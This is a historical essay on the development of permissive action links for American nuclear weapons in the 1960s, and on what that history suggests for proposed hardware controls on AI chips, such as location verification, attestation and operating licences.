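# Locks on nuclear weapons and the prospects for hardware controls on AI chips

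## What a use-control lock does, and what chip-level controls would do

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that keeps anyone from arming it without the right code. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, when it had thousands of weapons spread over bases at home and abroad and wanted the decision to use them to stay with the president. In the 2020s, researchers, think tanks and some members of Congress began to propose controls for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. A chip might help its exporter check which country it is in, prove what software it is running, or stop working when its owner has no current licence. PALs have been in use for some sixty years, but chip controls in the hardened form their supporters want have almost no history.

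### Use control, safety and security

American officials class the PAL as a form of use control. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter in a manual on weapon safety, gives the standard definition of use control as measures that allow authorised use of a weapon and prevent or delay unauthorised use. By including "delay", the Department allowed for the possibility that someone with the weapon, tools and time might eventually defeat a lock. Delay is useful only if someone is coming to recover the weapon.

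The same chapter covers other controls besides the PAL. Command disablement lets a weapon's holders disable critical parts of the warhead. An active protection system may detect tampering and disable those parts without an order. This is an example of tamper response, a design that makes a device useless if someone tries to bypass its lock. Bombers and land-based missiles had their own coded systems outside the warhead. A unit could also remove a vital component and store it elsewhere until an order came.

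Safety, in the narrower sense, means preventing accidents, while a coded lock guards against someone who wants to set the weapon off. In the early 1970s Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy, of the weapons laboratory Sandia, studied the risks in the American stockpile and briefed officials with a display of circuit boards that had burned in real incidents. Burr (2014), a historian at the National Security Archive in Washington, writes that they feared, among other things, that a fire could activate a weapon's internal battery and arm it. They worried most about loaded bombers on the runway.

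Use control and safety still overlap in the hardware. The Department of Defense called them "inseparable" and required designers to assess any use-control feature against the safety requirements as well. A lock sits in the arming circuitry, so a badly designed one could cause the accident that safety engineers are trying to prevent.

Physical security uses guards, fences and vaults to keep people away from the weapon. Use control matters when those fail, or when the person at the weapon is supposed to be there. An American sentry guarding bombs at a West German airbase in 1960 had only physical security to rely on. A visiting scientist advised him to shoot at the bombs if the German pilots ran for their aircraft without orders.

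### The always/never problem

Weapon designers describe their task as making a weapon that always works when properly ordered and never works otherwise. Sandia's documentary *Always/Never*, completed in 2010, takes its title from this description. Burr published and annotated the film after it was released under the Freedom of Information Act.

The two demands conflict because most measures that serve "never" add a step that can fail when the weapon is needed. The code may not reach the crew, or the mechanism may jam. Removing the step makes the weapon more reliable in war but easier to misuse in peacetime. Safety measures that don't involve codes can create the same conflict. In the 1980s, designers and safety experts wanted a less sensitive explosive in the W-88, a warhead for submarine missiles, so that an accident would be less likely to scatter plutonium or detonate the weapon. The Navy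 overruled them because the extra weight would have reduced either the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, told Burr that for much of the Cold War and since, the balance in controlling the most destructive forces leaned "much more strongly toward always". Blair had worked under those arrangements and was also a critic of them, and he complained that the film's makers had cut most of what he told them. His claim is general and needs to be tested against particular weapons and services.

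### Custody, codes and authority

The purpose of a PAL is to separate use from possession, as a chapter title in the Sandia film puts it. Custody means physical possession. The unlock code is the number that opens the lock. Authority is the right to order use. The crew receives it as a message, which is separate from the code even when the two are sent together.

NATO's procedures, as the Department of Defense described them in 1996, separated custody of nuclear weapons from authority to use them. An American unit kept custody of weapons that allied aircraft would carry. In war, NATO commanders would send mission authority to the allied unit, while American commanders would send release authority to the American custodians. The custodians would hand over a weapon only after a valid order had come by both routes.

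A lock adds a further barrier to using a weapon. A thief who steals a locked weapon has custody of it but neither the authority nor the code to use it. A crew with a valid order but no code is unable to carry out the order, which is a failure of "always". An officer who has the weapon and the code can use it without an order. That officer is an insider, meaning someone with legitimate access to a controlled device, its codes or its supply chain. A lock gives no protection against an insider who already knows the code, but it does reduce how many people could use the weapon without an order, provided that those who hold the codes guard them closely.

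### AI chips and the export controls

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Many are descended from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes accelerators from gaming GPUs by their massive parallel processing, fast access to memory and circuitry specialised for AI. By early 2024 an AI supercomputer already consisted of tens of thousands of these chips, networked together in a building the size of several football fields. One stolen accelerator therefore matters much less than one stolen bomb, and the worry is that someone could accumulate many of them.

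In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips and related hardware to China. Officials feared that AI systems trained on these chips could assist cyberattacks, the design of biological weapons and mass surveillance, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A year later the department extended the rules to some consumer GPUs and required licences for exports to dozens more countries that it suspected of passing chips on. In late 2024 it added chips that use advanced high-bandwidth memory. Some controls have also been loosened. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes a series of policy shifts, including renewed licensing of sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip.

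Export controls are legal rules about chips that leave the country. Exporters check buyers against an official list of banned organisations, but a smuggler can set up a new shell company in days for a few thousand dollars. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Nothing in the chips prevented their use there. In the terms used for weapon locks, the new holder gained custody of the chips and the ability to use them at the same time, and lacked only authority.

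CNAS concluded that no widely deployed technical measure could stop an unauthorised holder from using an AI chip after export. That gap is real, though CNAS favours technical remedies, and its account of the weakness of paper controls also supports its own proposals.

### Three functions proposed for chips

As a remedy, it recommends the hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into an AI chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) to help enforce a rule about the chip's location or use. Similar mechanisms are already common. Apple uses one to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses one to check that the chips in its data centres haven't been tampered with. Proposals for AI chips vary widely, but three functions recur.

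Location verification is any method of checking that an exported chip is where its exporter says it is. In the ping-based version, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the measure, says it is not a kill switch, because a chip that had been moved would keep working as before. The group was answering critics and had reason to stress this, but the design supports the claim. The check only measures distance, so any penalty has to come from an official who reads the result.

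Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it is running. The signature lets someone check remotely that the statement came from that chip and has not been altered. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes how owners could use such methods to prove how much computation or which data went into a training run, without handing over the data itself. These methods are needed because computing is harder to inspect than nuclear material, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can tell a power programme from a weapons programme by measuring how far the uranium has been enriched, but permitted and forbidden computations leave no physical traces by which an inspector in a data centre could tell them apart.

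An operating licence is a renewable digital permission without which a chip stops working or works less well. CNAS would make the chip depend on a key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. A variant called offline licensing has the chip use up its licence as it computes, then slow down or shut off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reserves this for cases where the risks from AI warrant it or the chips' holder is less trusted.

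| Function | What the authority gets | Does it deny use? | Resemblance to a weapon lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A limit on how far the chip can be from a known server | No | Slight; closer to a stock check |
| Attestation | A signed statement of the chip's identity or software | No | Slight; closer to an inspection |
| Operating licence | The power to let permission lapse | Yes | Strong; the chip needs a valid key to run normally |

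Only the licence can block a chip's use. The other two controls give information to an authority, which must then act by some other means. A government could combine the controls. CNAS suggests, for instance, refusing to renew the licence of any chip whose owner will not take part in a required check.

Even the licence differs from a PAL in ways that bear on the always/never problem. A PAL stays locked for years and has to open once, in an emergency, whereas a licensed chip runs all day and needs its permission renewed throughout its working life. A fault in the licensing system would therefore idle a paying customer's machines in peacetime. A licence can also slow a chip instead of stopping it, while a bomb cannot be partly armed. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises full shutdown as too drastic for many threats and disruptive to other work on the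 same system, and argues for continuous limits on speed instead.

A government normally guards the weapons it locks, whereas a chip sits in the buyer's own building. CNAS concedes that commercial security features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware. Some designers have proposed something close to the tamper response in weapons. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and a separate processor that can verify how the chip is used and, optionally, enforce rules on its use.

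Legislators have so far been more cautious than the designers. The draft Chip Security Act, an American bill, is mainly about checking the location of exported chips, a measure that hardly resembles a weapon lock. According to CSIS, the draft avoided any suggestion of a mandatory kill switch and put off performance throttling until after a feasibility study.

### Who has made the comparison

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge and eighteen others published in February 2024, explicitly cites permissive action links as the precedent for a possible shared "start switch" for the riskiest training runs. Chips would begin work only after several parties, perhaps a regulator, an auditor and an international body, had each signed the job cryptographically. The University of Cambridge's accompanying press release,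 *Artificial intelligence*, put the comparison more loosely, as "a mechanism familiar from nuclear weapons".

Belfield and his co-authors presented the switch as speculative, and warned that everyone with a veto would hold enormous power over technical progress. Their use of the precedent is slightly imprecise. They described PALs as systems that need several authorised people to unlock a weapon, but the Department of Defense defines them by their coded inputs, and how many people must take part depends on how a service divides and guards the codes. The same report also discusses chips that would stop or slow down when a licence expired. Such chips are closer to a coded lock, but the report does not make that comparison there.

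Most other nuclear comparisons in this literature concern materials and treaties. Belfield compared regulating computing power to international controls on nuclear supplies, which also focus on an input that is slow and expensive to produce. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares the possible effects of AI on international security with those of nuclear technology. Neither comparison depends on what happened when soldiers had to use the locks.

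### What one historical record can support

That experience comes mostly from one country's arsenal, with a few others for comparison. A well-documented failure proves that such a failure is possible and can also show why it happened, but it doesn't show how often such failures occur. One failure in one programme would be expected if nine in ten such programmes went wrong, and it would not be very surprising if only one in ten did.

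The known cases are also not a random sample, because they came to light only when somebody talked or an archive opened. Burr notes that *Always/Never* avoids topics its makers believed to be classified, does not name the foreign countries where the United States had stored weapons, and could not cover a 1958 accident in Morocco because it was still officially secret. Some lock failures may be missing from the record for the same reason. Most of the uneventful years in which a lock worked are missing too, because nobody writes about them. No unauthorised nuclear explosion has ever taken place, but this is consistent with good locks, good guards, or nobody having seriously tried.

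Knowing why locks failed is more useful than knowing how often. If officers worked around a lock because they feared it would stop them firing in time, the operator of a data centre might have a similar motive to work around a licence. That would depend on facts about data centres, such as what an hour of idle chips costs and who would notice the workaround.

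## The first locks on American weapons in Europe, 1960 to 1962

The United States developed its first coded locks because of weapons it had promised to its allies. In December 1957 NATO's heads of government agreed to stockpile American nuclear weapons in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. The United States then negotiated an agreement with each ally that had aircraft or missiles able to carry them. A typical clause made custody "the responsibility of the United States". According to *State Department Role in Atomic Weapon Stockpile*, an internal paper of the period, the agreements neither defined nor implied how the United States was to exercise control.

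Inside the United States, custody had meanwhile passed from civilians to the military. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built the weapons, had at first held them too. By fiscal year 1961 it kept less than a tenth of the stockpile, according to a paper that Belk, a White House aide, sent to the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*).

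### The committee's tour

In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, inspected NATO bases in Europe. Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory went with them as scientific adviser. At one airbase he saw fighter-bombers marked with West German Iron Crosses and loaded with American bombs, and he gave the American sentry there his advice about shooting at the bombs.

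Agnew told this story years afterwards, and its details vary. In the Sandia film, as Burr reports, the sentry was unsure what he would do if the pilots left without orders. In another later account, quoted on a Columbia University web page about the locks, the sentry already planned to shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. That account also describes the party finding much the same arrangement in Turkey, and includes the caveat that the exact details are hazy.

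A firmer source is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), the transcript of a secret meeting held less than two years after the tour. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, was speaking to General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who was about to take command of NATO's forces in Europe. Holifield did not mention the sentry, but he said that the United States had kept technical custody of the weapons, as the law required, with very little real custody, and that for practical purposes friendly nations now had them. He feared espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments. He also feared that officers might seize the weapons in what he called "a Colonel's Revolt".

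Holifield worried most about aircraft on quick reaction alert, which stood loaded on the runway, ready to leave at short notice. The Pentagon had let the host nation guard these aircraft as well as fly them. He thought this strained the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted the transfer and possession of nuclear weapons and never used the word "custody". He said that most of Congress believed the services were following the law when they were in fact evading it. The committee therefore had both legal and safety concerns, and a device that strengthened American control would partly address both.

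### A switch designed for safety

A prototype of the device already existed, built for another purpose. Stevens (2001) describes its origins in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. He was an engineer at Sandia for three decades but did not work on the lock programme, so he relied on documents and conversations with people who did.

In the late 1950s Sandia was adding environmental sensing devices to warheads. These keep a weapon from arming until they detect the conditions of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration. Atomic demolition munitions, charges that soldiers would place by hand, never fly, so the devices had no distinctive environment to sense. For these, Sandia engineer Donald Wilkes invented a switch that would close only on a particular coded signal from outside the weapon. Nobody intended the signal to be secret, and Stevens notes that it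 was not a code in the cryptographic sense.

Two of Wilkes's colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, described the switch to Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960. After seeing the European bases, Agnew realised that a switch that kept a weapon inert until the right signal arrived would also prevent a pilot without the signal from using it. Stevens says Agnew realised this after he returned, but Holifield remembered him raising the idea of an electronic device, with Americans holding the master control, during the tour. The committee asked Agnew and John Foster, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, to look into possible uses. In February 1961 it sent the new president, John F. Kennedy, a report recommending electronic devices to improve custody and command.

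The lock was at first a coded switch in the weapon's arming path. Sandia insisted from the start that it be separate from the safety switches, because the two have to operate at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target, but the crew must be able to unlock the weapon as soon as possible after a valid order so that they are ready to carry it out.

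Analysts had worried about deliberate misuse before the tour. In 1958 Fred Iklé, a social scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, wrote a report on the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation. In June 1960 the Department of Defense issued a directive requiring "positive measures" to prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching, firing or releasing a weapon without proper authority. Stevens believes that this requirement addressed Iklé's main concern. So the Pentagon already had a rule against what alarmed Agnew six months later, but the rule did not specify whether a positive measure had to be hardware or could be an armed guard.

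### The military's objections

The services preferred the guard. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote a paper on custody, which John Pender, a State Department lawyer, reviewed that July in the department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961). By his account, the Chiefs found that nothing needed to change, and they distrusted anything that might let someone bypass the established chain of command. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his memorandum, reprinted as OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, Pender was most troubled by his feeling that units in the field would use their weapons when and how they saw fit, without waiting for the president. His department was seeking a say in these matters, which may have influenced his reading of the Chiefs.

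Lemnitzer made a better case when he met the committee in September 1962. He accepted that the lock was useful in certain areas, but he worried that communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous. If an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops would be left with weapons that did not work. He said that a device "hurried through" without regard to this could in effect disarm them.

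Evidence from the time supports him. Holifield himself recalled a base that depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach General Lauris Norstad, Lemnitzer's predecessor, in Paris. Lemnitzer replied that much work had gone into communications but some of the new systems would not be running for several months. In the autumn of 1961 a Pentagon task force had found command facilities in Europe so vulnerable that the enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorise their use, even under the procedures then in force. A lock that needed a number from headquarters would have depended on the same communications and command facilities.

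The services also feared that a hastily added component might stop a weapon from working even when the troops had received the right code. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, looked into this in May 1962 and reported general agreement that such a simple device would not make the weapons less reliable. He was perhaps too confident about the equipment as a whole. According to Stevens, the batteries that powered the locks' control equipment later began to fail, as did their chargers. Sandia had to keep engineers in Europe to help the troops and send home reports that would guide design changes. Some officers concluded that civilians had forced unreliable hardware on them, and Stevens knew military men who still resented it decades later.

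The resentment had started before the locks. Some people at Sandia called the earlier safety devices "goofproofers" because they protected against handling mistakes. Someone bluntly told a Sandia manager that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel. A coded lock was a greater affront because it also guarded against disobedience.

The services also argued that better guarding would be enough, and by September 1962 they had a stronger case than in 1960. A recent inspection had found great improvement in the security of the weapons assigned to NATO. The services were choosing and training American custodians more carefully and checking their backgrounds and emotional stability. These measures reduced the danger from an unstable American, but they did much less to stop an allied squadron acting on its own government's orders, because a handful of American custodians could hardly hold off a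 whole base.

### Three studies and a change of name

Kennedy issued his first directive on the problem on 6 April 1961. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* gives its subject as improving the security of nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. Stevens recounts that three committees under military officers or Pentagon officials conducted Top Secret studies that year of whether hardware should help prevent such use.

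Marvin Stern, an assistant director of research and engineering at the Pentagon, led the study in the spring. He had already sent the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, a memorandum on 22 March, warning of a "finite probability" of an accidental detonation despite the existing safety devices. He proposed an interlock that would keep a weapon from being triggered until someone released it. Like Wilkes, he was thinking largely about safety. An electronic interlock could prevent both accidental and unauthorised detonation, but it was years away. A mechanical one could be ready sooner and would stop unauthorised use, but it would not stop a field commander from firing too early.

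Pender supported the idea, but he noted that although the interlock would prevent friendly forces from using a weapon without authority, it would not prevent them from seizing one. It might therefore fail to settle the dispute with Congress, which was about possession. He acknowledged that it would probably remove the main motive for seizure, since few people would want a bomb they couldn't use.

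Earle Partridge, a retired Air Force general, led the study that summer. On 31 August, as the Berlin crisis worsened, Kennedy asked for Partridge's urgent advice on controlling the weapons in Europe. Rusk (1961), the secretary of state, summarised Partridge's preliminary answer for Kennedy in *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*. Partridge thought the safeguards were adequate against accidents and against the seizure of weapons meant for American forces, but he wanted stronger custody for weapons meant for allied forces. Commanders already had orders not to fire without specific authority, and Partridge said that the "permissive link" would make those controls more effective. He urged the Pentagon and the AEC to give it priority.

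Partridge had spent little time on where the weapons were. He covered the subject in one sentence of his report, judging their deployment appropriate on the basis of "limited inspections". He added that sentence after his first draft, when someone pointed out that Kennedy had asked about it. Rusk suggested that the Pentagon look again.

A committee on weapon arming, connected with the Pentagon's atomic support agency, carried out the last of the three studies in the winter of 1961–62. Stevens writes that some of the studies, which he doesn't identify, recommended no hardware because their members believed that security measures were sufficient. Stern had proposed an interlock in March and Partridge favoured the link, so the recommendations against hardware more likely came from the winter committee, or from other reviews such as the Joint Chiefs' paper. At the end of 1961 the advisers did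 not all support the lock, but the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, had already directed its development, as Rusk mentioned to Kennedy in October.

During these studies the services insisted on changing the name from "prescribed action link", used in the early papers, to "permissive action link". Stevens calls the change a subtle but critical reference to the quarrel between civilian and military interests. He doesn't explain the difference, but presumably "prescribed" suggested that someone else dictated what a commander could do, while "permissive" suggested that the device let him act. The abbreviation and the switch itself stayed the same. Rusk was already writing "permissive link" in October 1961, but the old name was still used in Congress in August 1962, when Holifield announced a hearing on the "Prescribed Action Link".

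Meanwhile, Smith and Cotter were promoting the device in Washington. They briefed civilian and military agencies so often that their roughly 25-pound demonstration set became regular hand luggage on the daily flights from Albuquerque.

### Wiesner's options and Memorandum 160

Kennedy made his decision on 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains both this order and Wiesner's memorandum of 29 May, which set out the choices.

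Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, in order of technical difficulty. The easiest was to guard against a single psychotic individual, which existing measures had already partly achieved. The second was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control. The third was to stop American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat. The hardest was to prevent an organised group or a foreign power from using a weapon it had seized by force. Wiesner said that the locks then available could not fully achieve this last aim. It would require a self-destructing tamper response, which engineers had not yet developed.

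He said the equipment left "something to be desired", but he thought it good enough for a crash programme because prototypes existed and production could start soon. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get the coded switch. Some bombs that were hard to refit, and some short-range weapons, would use simpler mechanical locks or special safes until something better was ready. He had no specific proposal for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might carry close to the front.

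Wiesner answered the readiness objection by pointing out that any level of command could hold the code. If circumstances required, even the American custodian at the weapon could have it, and the weapon would then be as ready as it was without a lock. But that custodian would also be as free to misuse the weapon as before. Installing locks would therefore settle rather little until somebody set the rules for the codes. This flexibility made the programme easier for commanders to accept, but it also meant that a count of the weapons with locks would not show how much control the president had gained.

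Wiesner then gave the AEC's estimates for five programmes.

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft normally on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| 2 | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| 3 | All weapons assigned to allied forces, including the British | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
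| 4 | As option 3, plus American weapons dispersed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| 5 | As option 4, plus those American weapons in Britain and weapons for carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth and committed the government to buying devices for all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, then or later, for both American and allied forces. McNamara was to draw up a schedule and consult Rusk about the political problems, and the AEC was to begin urgent research on more advanced locks. The administration asked Congress for an extra $23.3 million, and according to Stevens, Congress appropriated $23 million.

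More than half of this money was for American forces. By Wiesner's figures, locking every weapon assigned to an ally would have cost $10.2 million, and the other $13.2 million was for weapons that Americans both held and would fire. The military objected most to locking this second group. Lemnitzer saw no reason to rush to lock weapons that foreigners had no chance of obtaining.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy by now largely agreed with him. Holifield complained that the administration had gone further than the committee expected. He wanted locks to protect against spies and saboteurs abroad, and thought that on American ships they would only cause delay. He blamed the wider scope partly on a principle of uniformity that officials at the White House, Defense and State insisted on. Those officials had recently removed certain high-yield weapons from American alert aircraft because they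 had decided not to give them to allied ones. Several committee members had written to Kennedy in May that they disagreed with this reasoning.

Applying the locks uniformly would have helped diplomatically, since an ally could hardly take offence at a lock that the Americans also put on their own bombs. But Wiesner's aims had also included preventing unauthorised use by "our own" forces, so distrust of allies was not the only motive. The papers don't show which motive mattered more to Kennedy. Within two years, the body that had first asked for the locks was resisting their extension.

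### Locks in exchange for dispersal

According to later accounts such as the Columbia University page, the military services resisted the locks for a long time but eventually accepted them because of the freedom they offered. In a crisis, commanders want to scatter their weapons, since an enemy can destroy or capture a few central stores much more easily than many small sites. But scattering also spreads the guards thinly and puts more weapons within reach of people who might misuse them. If a stolen weapon is useless without a code, these risks matter less, and a president should be more willing to let commanders scatter the weapons.

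Civilians were thinking along these lines by the autumn of 1961. Rusk summarized the Partridge report and attached a draft letter for Kennedy to send to McNamara. Norstad had spoken of keeping nuclear weapons away from front-line units, which might fire them to avoid losing them. In the letter, Kennedy would ask whether this would affect the deployment of weapons like the Davy Crockett, "at least before" the permissive link was available. Whoever drafted it assumed that more weapons could be deployed near the front once they had locks. Seven months later, Wiesner had no lock to offer for the Davy Crockett.

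By then the administration had linked the two issues. A caption by the National Security Archive states that Kennedy and Bundy halted the dispersal of weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. Gilpatric and Bundy gave the committee's senior members a similar account on 1 May 1962, according to *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), a staff record of the meeting. About 500 warheads had gone to Europe for allied forces before Kennedy took office, and no substantial number had followed while officials studied custody, control and protection. Kennedy had now agreed to send about 1,000 more. Some 125 were for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defence. One of his conditions was that the government give top priority to installing permissive links, first in the Jupiter missiles and then in other systems.

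When Holifield asked about the timing, Gilpatric answered that the new weapons would go out before anyone had installed the links. The condition was therefore a promise about priorities and did not hold back any warhead until its lock was ready. Kennedy signed Memorandum 160 only five weeks later. Because the White House released the weapons first, it had to rely on its own persistence to get the locks fitted. A government that offers chip makers wider exports in return for built-in controls will face the same choice about which comes first.

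Gilpatric said that the United States had sold its allies the aircraft and missiles and must now supply the warheads or face charges of bad faith. He conceded that this put the cart before the horse. His reasons for sending the weapons had little to do with locks. Norstad wanted the weapons so that his own forces could cover Soviet targets. Senator Henry Jackson objected that the plan amounted to proliferation, and nobody at the meeting replied that the locks would prevent it. Administration officials did advise against publicizing custody in detail until the links had made custody more effective.

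The papers from these two years therefore support the view that the White House struck a bargain within the government, releasing weapons in return for a commitment to lock them. They contain much less evidence that commanders accepted the locks because they expected to be able to disperse weapons more freely. Lemnitzer was about to command the forces that would benefit, so he had every reason to make that argument in September 1962 if he believed it. He spoke instead about broken communications and the need for flexibility. Officers may have come to value the locks for allowing freer dispersal in later years, after they had experience with them. The argument also had a technical problem in 1962, because weapons dispersed where an enemy might overrun them need locks that hold after capture, and Wiesner had just told Kennedy that the available equipment could not guarantee that.

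### When the first kits arrived

Stevens writes that Air Force units with custody of certain missiles received the first kits about seven months after the AEC authorised the money, which he considers remarkably fast. The year he appears to give, 1961, is almost certainly wrong. On 1 May 1962 Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told the committee that work on the Jupiters could start that summer. At the end of May Wiesner still said installation could begin "in the immediate future".

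The date depends on which funding Stevens meant. Congress was still considering the supplementary request in mid-September 1962, and seven months later would be the spring of 1963. If he meant an earlier grant from the AEC's own funds, the date could be in 1962. The Columbia University page, citing a later work, reports that some locks were in place by the Cuban missile crisis that October, though not on the Jupiters in Turkey. From this evidence, we can say only that the first kits reached units between the late summer of 1962 and the middle of 1963.

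The delay mattered in Turkey, where the Turks controlled the Jupiter missiles and the Americans controlled the warheads. No locks had been fitted, so the remaining safeguard during the crisis was an order to the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without Kennedy's explicit permission. This was much like the safeguard Agnew had recommended to the sentry. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme first claim on resources, but the services took many more years to complete it.

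## Hardening the locks and managing their codes after 1962

In Memorandum 160, Kennedy had also told the AEC's laboratories to develop stronger locks, including ones that would make a weapon destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass them. Engineers had the technology ready by the end of 1965, but the weapons already in Europe kept their older locks for years afterwards, and some had no lock.

### From disguise to tamper response

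Someone without the code can try to find it or bypass the lock. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, who published a history of the PAL in 1987, wrote that designers saw bypassing as the real challenge from the beginning. The designers had attached the first locks to the weapon's existing electrical system and recognised that a capable person could get round them fairly easily. As one early defence, they disguised the switch so that its appearance and markings revealed little about its purpose to anyone without the weapon's manual. This might have confused a thief, but an insider could read the manual.

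Designers later put the lock deep inside the weapon, where it was almost inaccessible. In more recent weapons, they also enclosed the lock, or the whole weapon, in a protective skin. Breaking through the skin automatically damages the weapon so that it cannot detonate. The Livermore laboratory started work on this kind of tamper response in 1961, instead of trying to build an indestructible lock, and had shown by 1964 that the approach would work.

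Designers also limited guessing, so that too many wrong codes would disable the weapon. Either defence could deprive the rightful owner of a weapon. A crew that kept entering a wrong code, perhaps because it had been garbled in transmission, could disable its own bomb, which would then have to go back to the factory for reassembly. That would be expensive in peacetime, and in a war the bomb would be effectively useless.

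By 1987, according to Stein and Feaver, specialists believed that even someone with a stolen weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate the weapon without the code. One weapons designer compared bypassing a lock to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Unlike the disguised switch, these locks did not depend on the attacker's ignorance.

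Outsiders cannot check how well the locks would hold. An admiral, writing about ten years before Stein and Feaver, said only that the devices reduced the probability of an unauthorised detonation. At a closed hearing, Senator Stuart Symington asked for the minimum time that the existing locks, and then the new ones, could delay someone from arming a weapon. Censors deleted both answers from the published transcript, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology* (1973). His questions suggest that Congress still thought of a lock as a way to gain time.

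### The published generations

Officials sorted the locks into lettered categories. Published accounts date them only loosely, and some of the dates below are inferred from officials' statements from 1973 and historians' accounts from 1987.

| Lock | Code length | Approximate date | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | From the early 1960s; still common in 1981 | Two people could each hold half of the longer code |
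| Category A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | Early 1960s | Electromechanical switch for missiles |
| Category B | Apparently 4 digits | On bombs by 1973 | Holders could check or change the code and relock the weapon; later models limited wrong attempts |
| Category C | 6 digits | Uncertain; perhaps a late model of B | Limited wrong attempts |
| Category D | 6 digits | Probably the new type described in 1973; in use by 1987 | Several codes for different groups of weapons and different purposes; tamper response |
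| Category F | 12 digits | In use by 1987 | Similar to D, with a longer code |

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values and a six-digit code has a million. If a lock allowed, say, ten attempts, someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening a four-digit lock and a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening a six-digit one. Without a limit on attempts, a longer code only makes the guessing take longer. A lock that accepts several codes is easier to open by guessing, so it needs longer codes to be equally secure.

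### Sandia's adversary teams

Sandia's engineers called the designer of a lock a "whitehat" and the person who tried to defeat it a "blackhat". Stevens's account of how this practice developed between 1962 and 1965 draws on a working paper he put together in 1981, when he was about to take over the division that did this work. Some of the details are colleagues' recollections.

According to one such recollection, Sandia sent a prototype of the first electromechanical switch to the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking organisation, whose staff tried for about two weeks to find the code and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as the switch's inventor, Donald Wilkes, was not satisfied with this result, so he tried himself and found the code.

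The independent agency failed to open the lock, while a close colleague of the inventor succeeded. The usual reason for using an independent adversary is that designers overlook their own mistakes, but Stevens thought the episode suggested that deep immersion in the technology might matter more than independence. A single case can't settle that, but it shows that a lock may be weak even if a respected outside reviewer has failed to open it. It also suggests that the people best able to defeat a lock may be those who work beside its designers.

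At Sandia, Kane continued to attack electromechanical designs, while Chuck Gross, an electronics specialist, attacked the competing electronic ones. Sandia's managers worried that their staff were too specialised in nuclear weapons. So from July 1963 to November 1965 they paid two outside contractors, the Stanford Research Institute and a new local firm called Braddock, Dunn and McDonald, to work as blackhats on the two main candidate technologies.

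Sandia had people to spare for this work because the United States had stopped atmospheric tests and the Pentagon was ordering few new weapons. Advanced development, work on technology that no weapon programme had yet requested, grew from perhaps 10 or 15 per cent of Sandia's research and development to more than 40 per cent. In mid-1963 the AEC moved responsibility for the self-protecting system from Livermore to Sandia.

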